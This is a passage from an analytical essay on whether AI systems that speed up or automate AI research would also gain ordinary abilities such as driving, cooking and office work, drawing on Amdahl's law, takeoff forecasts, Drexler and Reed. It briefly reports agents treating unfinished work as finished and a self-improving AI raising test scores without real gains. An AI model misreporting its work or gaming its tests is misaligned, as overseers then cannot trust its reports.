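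IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the measure on about 15,000 tasks from its July records, including staff messages, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate copy of Claude chose the level, so an AI was rating its own contribution. The method also misses work that leaves no written record, such as a conversation over lunch in which two researchers agree to drop a bad idea, which may save the company a month of work.

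OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. However, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

The companies measured all of this themselves, and both have an interest in appearing far ahead. Even so, Anthropic has published a less flattering result. In a September 2026 system card (the test report that accompanies a new model), it said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI.

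Even so, AI has moved much faster than most of Owen's interviewees expected in 2024. The two most optimistic thought that within five years AI agents would carry out experiments from a researcher's written description. Anthropic says that Claude already matches or beats skilled people at this if the description is precise. One of the pessimists called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit. All eight expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it took over forming hypotheses and analysing results, and they have been right about that order so far.

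### A share of the code is not a share of the work

If Claude writes 80% of the code, one might think that research now goes five times as fast. To see why it needn't, suppose that a project takes one unit of time. AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The project now takes (1 − *p*) for the unchanged part and *p*/*s* for the faster part, so the overall speed-up is

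1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. They normally use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they improve one part of it.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does it 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The *p* in this formula is a share of the time that the work used to take, whereas Anthropic's 80% is a share of the lines of code, and the two can be very different. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 today, with Claude writing 80% of them, she still writes 160 herself, which is more than she did in 2024. Claude's lines could all be additions to what she used to write.

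That probably isn't what has happened at Anthropic. One employee reported not having written any code for about five months, and some of the code that Claude didn't write came from other automatic tools. But the example shows that the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much human work has gone away.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes for one type of error, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic didn't gain four years of progress, because it would hardly have paid someone to spend that long on the fixes, useful as they were. The company admits that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

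More code also means more work for the people who have to review it, and Anthropic says this has become a new bottleneck. The company now has Claude check every change as well. It looked back at the bugs that caused past failures of its website and found that Claude's checks would have caught about a third of them.

Researchers estimate a larger gain from AI than the code figures alone would justify. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. A fourfold gain requires *p* to be about 83% if Claude does its share of the work ten times as fast. Anthropic suspects that the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

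The finding that progress had not doubled suggests a lower figure. At the same tenfold speed, Anthropic's overall pace would have doubled if Claude had sped up about 56% of everything that progress depends on. That total includes waiting for large experiments to run, which a faster programmer can't shorten. So a researcher could produce four times as much while the company advanced less than twice as fast.

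The formula assumes that AI does the same work faster, but AI might also do better work. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI soon overtakes people, imagines a system that is superhuman at choosing experiments but poor at carrying them out. It argues that progress could more than double even if experiments took as long as before, because each would teach the researchers more. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a forum post, answers that AI research involves many different activities, and that good choices can't make up for delays in all of them. It also suggests that models will become good at carrying out experiments long before they become good at choosing them.

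### Choosing what to try next

Claude is extremely good at research when someone else has set the goal and a program can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. (The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so nobody should expect real training to speed up by anything like that much.)

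Claude has also run a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents came up with the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method also didn't work as well on full-size models, which matters more to an AI company than the score.

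To test judgement more directly, Anthropic looked at 129 occasions on which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which had been told how the work turned out, rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better than what the researcher did 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

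But those were cases where the researcher had made a poor choice. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. This makes the models worth consulting when a researcher is stuck, but not good enough to direct the research.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in spring 2026 by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how AI agents performed on software engineering (SWE) and AI research. The agents built two large pieces of software almost alone, and the researcher estimated that they did between three and twelve months' worth of useful human work on them. On an AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well, they made only a few days' progress, or slightly more than a week's. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which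 to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

The researcher explains this difference by how easy the work is to check. An agent that writes software can also write tests for it and keep fixing whatever fails, so it can make many bad decisions without ruining the result. The researcher says that most of the research AI companies do can't be checked this easily, though some parts can, such as building a simple internal tool or trying out different instructions for a model on a benchmark that is inexpensive to run.

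Redwood Research roughly estimated that the best models' time horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. These estimates imply that the time horizon differs by a factor of 40 to 60 between two kinds of work that one engineer might do in the same week. A model's abilities can evidently be uneven within AI research as well as outside it.

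The agents also had faults that are common among office workers. They skipped parts of long tasks, treated unfinished work as finished, and lost track of the work's purpose. The researcher thought that fifteen minutes of human advice a day would help a lot, although the agents weren't very good at using advice.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), giving two unpublished research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions could use the agents' programming but rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to establish how often this happens, and newer models have come out since.

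### Speeding up research and replacing researchers

If "help" means speeding up research, an AI can help build AI without having ordinary abilities. Even if the true gain is well below what Anthropic's staff believe, a tool that does large parts of most tasks helps substantially. The models that provide this help can't cook or drive as an ordinary adult does. Claude Fable 5 completed less than a sixth of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, and no model has yet shown that it can hold down an ordinary office job. The models are still useful in research because researchers make up for their faults.

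AI systems might be able to give more help of this kind without becoming more like an ordinary adult. Anthropic argues that researchers usually make progress by making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that they rarely need a brilliant idea. It says Claude is very good at this trial-and-error work. Redwood's researcher thinks that engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up research a lot if they worked fast enough. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account, says in Import AI (2026) that AI can already automate a major component of AI R&D and so speed up everyone who works on it.

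But Amdahl's law limits how far this can go. The *AI 2027* forecast expects a superhuman coder to make AI research 5 times as fast, a superhuman AI researcher 25 times and a superintelligent one 250 times. For research to go 5 times as fast, people could still do at most a fifth of the original work at their old speed. That limit falls to 4% for 25 times and 0.4% for 250 times. Almost any everyday weakness, such as forgetting why an experiment began, could spoil more than 0.4% of the work.

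So the larger the speed-up, the fewer abilities the AI can lack. One commenter on the Amdahl's law post said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. He expected most kinds of work to be fully automated at around the same time, except those that need vision or a body. His view is close to the claim about office work, but it doesn't cover cooking or driving.

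Judgement is the hardest part to predict. Another commenter, who helped write the forecast, believes the ability to tell a promising idea from a poor one is fairly general. If so, an AI that could judge experiments well would probably also notice a customer's generous offer, which Claudius failed to do. Redwood's researcher suspects that judgement mostly comes from the first stage of training or from practice in a particular field, and doesn't carry over well to other fields. In that case, an AI might run an excellent research programme and still manage a shop badly.

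The evidence so far fits Redwood's view better, since models have become excellent programmers without becoming equally good at deciding what to program. But to replace researchers, an AI would need both good judgement about experiments and the ability to work reliably over many weeks. Office work demands the same reliability, so such an AI would probably have most of the abilities a new clerk needs.

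No such system exists yet, so this is an argument about what one would need. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a forecasting model that uses deliberately conservative assumptions and gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI R&D. In 2025, Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. On either forecast, AI will have sped up research for years before it can replace researchers.

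## Whether an AI researcher could build the abilities it lacks

Suppose an AI company has replaced its researchers with a system that chooses experiments, runs them and judges the results as well as they did, but can't drive, cook or run an office. If the system could build these abilities within a few months, hardly anyone would notice that it had lacked them. If it needed twenty years, it would be wrong for most practical purposes to claim that an AI able to build AI would have ordinary abilities.

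### Direct and indirect reach

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to expect such gaps to close. He distinguished a system's direct reach, which is what it can already do, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after building the abilities it needed. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, explains that he had several kinds of superhuman intelligence in mind, such as a large collection of smaller minds or a single mind that thinks better than ours. They would be good at different tasks, but each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach would be the same.

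AI research is a special skill because it can produce other abilities. A good enough AI researcher could build a system that cooks, while a chess champion can't turn skill at chess into skill at cooking. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, gives the example of an AI that uses its research skills to build its own social skills. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's notes on Bostrom's book, quotes his conclusion that a system able to increase its own intelligence has "all other intellectual abilities" within its indirect reach.

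Even if this is true, it gives little indication of how soon an AI would gain the abilities it lacks. Brain surgery is within the indirect reach of many teenagers, but they would need years of training before they could operate. Bostrom was also writing about intellectual abilities. The ones he thought most important for an AI that wanted power include strategy, persuasion, hacking and making money, and none of these is a manual skill like cooking.

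One member of the reading group pointed out that people 20,000 years ago could do far less than people today, and that changes in intelligence don't explain the difference. Most of it comes from knowledge that later generations built up. An AI researcher might likewise be extremely intelligent and still be unable to do something because nobody has recorded how.

### Better software on the same computers

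In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask how fast AI would improve once it could replace every remote research worker at the leading AI companies. They assume that the supply of computer chips stays fixed, so all progress has to come from software, which they take to include network design, the training method, the data and the tools around the model.

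A company with such a system could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They would improve the software, which would make them better researchers, able to improve it further. But the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Let *E* be all the research effort so far, and suppose that every time *E* doubles, the systems' output as researchers doubles *r* times. Their output is then proportional to *E*^*r*. If they do all the research, their output is also the rate at which *E* grows, so each doubling of *E* takes

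2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter |
| 2 | Half as long |
| 4 | One eighth as long |

Eth and Davidson conclude from past progress that *r* is probably above 1, in which case AI could improve dramatically within months. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, are more confident. Their *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) puts *r* at about 4, and reports that Davidson estimated it at 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in later work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect *r* to fall as software approaches its limits, so they don't think the doublings would keep getting shorter forever.

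A fixed number of computers can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new model can take months. Both limits could slow the process, though Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms could shorten the experiments and the training.

More efficient training could lead to other abilities indirectly, because it lets a company train a larger model on the same computers, and larger models tend to have new abilities. Eth and Davidson give the example of GPT-3, which was mostly a scaled-up version of GPT-2. GPT-2 largely produced incoherent text, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code. They also note that GPT-3 learned from much more text. All of its new abilities were things that people do in writing, so that text was full of examples. It is much less clear that a larger model would become good at turning fish in a pan, because text contains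 hardly any examples of the movements.

### From superhuman coder to everything else

*AI 2027* is more specific about the order in which abilities would arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a superhuman coder, which does the programming for AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher comes next, followed by one vastly better than any human researcher, and finally a superintelligence vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task. If the coder arrived in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence would be April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

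For the early steps, they mostly rely on new training environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the attempts. To teach judgement about research, for instance, one could ask a model whose training data ended six months ago to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. They admit that reliable answers for scoring such tasks seem really hard to get.

The last step, from AI research to all other cognitive tasks, matters most here because a system could in principle be vastly better than people at AI research and at nothing else. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this step would be about half as big as the one from a superhuman AI researcher to a vastly better one. They expect many research skills to transfer, especially if the training environments are designed to teach general skills. They give no measurements to support this, and experiments on smaller models have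 found only partial transfer. In a note added in December 2025, they say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

They estimate that human researchers would need 95 years to complete this last step without AI help, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million. Their forecast is short because they expect AI to do the work much faster.

| Speed of research compared with people alone | Time to do 95 years' work |
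|---|---|
| 5 times | 19 years |
| 25 times | 3.8 years |
| 250 times | 4.6 months |
| 2,000 times | 2.5 weeks |

In the simulation, the speedup in algorithmic progress rises from 250 to 2,000 times during the step, which takes about two months. But if the missing ability also depends on something faster thinking can't speed up, such as watching what cyclists do at junctions, that part of the work still takes as long as before.

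AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original forecast, which it replaced in December 2025. One important reason is that it assumes AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated.

### Many specialists instead of one generalist

Bostrom's argument allows an AI researcher to acquire an ability by building a separate system that has it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected most of AI to develop this way, as a collection of services. One service would develop new ones, so together they could eventually do almost everything, although no single service would need every ability.

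Drexler thought that comparing AI with people had led writers such as Bostrom to confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing something well, but because people learn by doing, we seldom need to separate the two. In AI they are easy to separate. A developer can train a system in a skill, freeze it and send out a million copies that never learn anything again. The system that does the training doesn't need the skill either, so one that can't drive could train another to drive.

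He imagined all possible tasks laid out in a space, with similar tasks close together and each service covering a patch, like a tile. When a task falls in a gap between tiles, a development service makes a new tile. Making it takes data and computing power, so the first person to ask for a new service has to wait and pay, but later users get it almost immediately.

Driving was one of his examples. He thought it implausible that the best way to make a car that drives skilfully and converses wittily would be to train one undivided system to do both. He thought it would be better to combine separate parts for vehicles, street scenes and human behaviour with others for discussing philosophy with the passengers. The parts could also learn in different places. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on roads would have few examples to learn from, but it could use a model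 of children's behaviour trained on playgrounds.

Language models have turned out more general than Drexler's account suggests, since one model now writes code, translates and discusses philosophy. His account fits movement better, because Waymo's robotaxis and the networks that control household robots are still mostly separate from the models that help with AI research. Combining the two can be difficult. Claude Mythos Preview helped the robot-arm network MolmoAct with unfamiliar kitchen tasks but made it worse at familiar ones.

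If Drexler is right, the claim could refer to a single program or to the whole collection of programs. The program that designs neural networks may be unable to drive, but the company that runs it can order a driving program whenever it wants one. Someone worried about losing their job would care about what the whole collection can do, while the single program would matter to someone asking whether the abilities that make up intelligence come together.

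General competence includes learning quickly, so we can judge the collection by how much practice it needs. If it could produce a competent driver from about as much practice as a human learner gets, it would be fair to credit it with an ordinary adult's ability, even if a separate network did the driving. If it needed twenty million miles of practice, it lacks the ability but has a way to acquire it.

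### Reed's case that the gap would last

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. He thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better and better scores on its tests without getting much better at what the tests are supposed to measure.

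Reed thinks AI becomes good at whatever it gets to practise, and he sees little sign of one underlying ability that improves everything. He cites Mechanize, a company that sells training environments and describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. He says AI companies wouldn't need to buy so many environments if training on some tasks carried over well to others.

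People need practice too, but very little. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, which suggests that a system with the right background could do the same. The hard part is getting that background, since the teenager has spent sixteen years moving around in the world. Still, Reed's premise is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because the amount of practice a new skill takes matters most. GPT-6 Astra got round the course in the car park after only one failed attempt.

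According to Reed, the data needed to train AI for most jobs doesn't exist, because the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Code is the main exception, because a program on the internet is the work itself. He compares training AI for other jobs to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He thinks most other skills are now in the position coding would be in if the internet had never existed.

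This argument is convincing for closing a business deal, but less so for ordinary physical skills. Waymo has records of hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and robotics companies pay people to operate robot arms and record the movements. Reed acknowledges that an AI company could hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he replies that this would be slow and expensive, and would make the company depend on the outside world. That is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence to emerge from an isolated data centre, but an AI researcher wouldn't be isolated if its company could hire people, buy robots and rent cars.

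**Learning from fewer examples won't help.** Today's models need far more examples than people do, and optimists expect automated research to fix this. Reed doubts that AI companies have a good record here, since much of the apparent improvement in algorithms seems to have come from better data. He also points out that even a system that needs very little data still needs some.

But people also have no experience of driving until their first lesson. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could gain that experience once someone gave it a car. So Reed also has to show that an AI researcher couldn't develop such an AI beforehand. He argues that the researcher would need a varied set of real problems, as evolution had, to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

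In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra suggests how it might manage without them. She asks what would happen if developers trained AI to learn well, mostly using games, code and simulations. An AI researcher could take a thousand games, train a model on 900 and measure how fast it learned the other 100. This would give a real score for learning speed, at least on games. Cotra points out that outsiders find such tests hard to build because they don't know what a model has already been trained on. An AI company does know, so its automated researcher wouldn't have this problem.

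Nobody knows yet whether a model that had become quick at learning games would also learn to drive quickly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects the outside world to limit the speed of AI progress, agrees that if skills learned in games carried over to open-ended tasks, that would be strong evidence against his view.

Reed argues that simulation won't help either, because an AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether it is getting better at it. He also notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding test. Similarly, Claude agents did very well on a research problem that people had set and scored, but their method worked less well on full-size models.

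Reed's other reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers want only becomes known when they choose between real products, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. He compares this with playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within about five minutes.

Some tasks, however, are much easier to simulate than others. In 2019, OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a real robot hand. No simulator copies friction and weight exactly, so the researchers varied them at random, and the network had to learn movements that worked in all the versions. It then worked on the real hand, though it usually failed when the cube was thoroughly scrambled. Hayek's point hardly applies to a task like this, because success doesn't depend on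 anyone's preferences. It applies a little to cooking, because people have to like the food, and a great deal to running a company against competitors.

**The missing skills have to come from use in the real world.** Reed expects AI to improve in most fields only as businesses adopt it and share what happens. Narayanan adds that people may not want AI to make its mistakes on them. He thinks this is why AI does better at research reports than at shopping, since a bad paragraph does little harm but a wrong purchase costs money.

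Drexler's work also suggests a reply to Reed. A person can learn only from their own driving and what others can explain, while a thousand cars that share their records gain experience a thousand times as fast. When one car makes a mistake, an update can correct it in all of them. Using AI in the real world might therefore take much less time than Reed expects, as long as the task is similar everywhere.

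Reed's argument is also about harder abilities. He doubts that a data centre could produce an AI able to cure Alzheimer's, run one of America's largest companies or win a presidential election. Most adults can't do these things either. Billions of people learn ordinary abilities, usually from a few helpers and without any rare data, so his premises are weaker when applied to those abilities.

### What it would take to teach a car to drive

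Suppose the automated researcher decides to build an AI that can drive. It has a car with electronic controls, plenty of computers, and a general model that can state the rules of the road and describe a street.

Some of the work an AI researcher would need to do is ordinary AI engineering. The general models in the car park took at least several seconds to choose each command, which is far too slow for traffic. The researcher could train a small network to make the same decisions twenty times a second, and it wouldn't need to know anything new about roads to do so.

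It could get other parts from simulation. The models in the car park kept confusing the left and right edges of the lane. A simulator can draw millions of lanes, and because it records where every cone is, it can mark each answer automatically. The pictures would have to vary a lot, since models trained on artificial clock faces still misread clocks with unusual hands. The researcher could test whether the training had worked within an afternoon by sending the car round some real cones.

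Other road users are harder to simulate. Suppose the simulator replays a recording of a cyclist who swung out to pass a parked van while a car waited behind her. If the simulated car doesn't wait, the recording no longer shows what she would have done, and the simulator has to predict it. If it predicts that cyclists always brake, the driving system will learn to push past them. Its scores will improve while its driving gets more dangerous, which is the problem Reed describes. The remedy is to record many real encounters between cars and cyclists, including some in which the car behaves differently.

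The two accounts differ mainly in how much road data this would take. By the time Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020, its cars had covered as many road miles as about 16,000 learners. To learn to drive from one learner's practice, a system would have to be 16,000 times as efficient with road data, which means doubling its efficiency about 14 times. Eth and Davidson report that image-recognition programs doubled in efficiency about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. At that rate, 14 doublings would take 17 and a half years. If AI made research 25 times as fast, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect of a superhuman AI researcher, the same 14 doublings would take a little over eight months.

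This calculation is very optimistic, because the 15 months refer to computing power, and progress in learning from less data may be much slower, as Reed believes. On the other hand, Waymo probably needed many of those miles to find rare problems and check that its cars were safe, rather than to teach them to drive.

However clever the researcher is, checking that a new system is safer than human drivers requires driving real miles. If *r* now stands for the number of injury crashes per mile, the chance of driving *d* miles without one is e^(−*rd*), which falls to 5% when *d* is about 3/*r*. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the system would have to drive about 800,000 miles without one before the researcher could be 95% confident that it was safer. Even a system as safe as Waymo's would have about a 40% chance of an injury crash in that distance, and if it had one,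 it would have to drive further.

Human drivers have 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone, so the required distance for these crashes rises to about 14 million miles. A hundred cars driving 20 hours a day at 25 miles an hour would take more than nine months to cover that. Waymo's present fleet, which drives over 4 million miles a week, could do it in about a month. If the researcher then changed the software substantially, it would have to decide how much of the old evidence still applied.

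So early progress could be very fast. If a car misses the first corner, a few attempts are enough to show whether a change has fixed the problem. But telling a fairly safe driver from a very safe one takes many miles of driving, and 25 times as much thinking doesn't make a car cover them any faster. Using more cars would collect the miles sooner, but someone has to pay for the cars and allow them on the road.

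A human learner can get a licence without driving 800,000 miles because the examiner, who watches for less than an hour, assumes that the learner has the eyesight, caution and common sense that people usually have. Nobody can assume this of a new machine, so an AI researcher might build a competent driver well before the researcher, or anyone else, had good reason to trust it.

### Kitchens and offices

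A robot can practise cooking more freely than driving, because ruining a dinner doesn't endanger strangers. A hundred robots in a warehouse can fry fish all day and share the results. But simulators are poor at modelling things that tear, stick or spill, so the researcher would need a lot of real food for training.

Real practice would probably also have helped Claude Opus 4.7 when its program couldn't get a robot dog to bring back a ball. The model would have had to try a program, watch where the ball went and change the program many times. An AI researcher could certainly do that if it had a robot dog, a ball and enough time.

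Office work is the easiest of the three to practise without a body, but in one respect it is the hardest to learn in advance, because it depends on facts particular to each office. Driving data can be pooled from many cars because a red light means the same thing on every street, whereas knowing that one supplier always delivers late doesn't help a clerk in another office. Most of these facts would not be in any central collection of data, and many change before anyone could add them.

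The researcher would therefore have to build a system that, like a new clerk, learns on the job and remembers what it has learned. It could train the system in thousands of simulated offices, each with its own awkward forms and outdated instructions, and reward the system for how soon it stopped making mistakes. A company could then test the system by giving it a real job for a few weeks.
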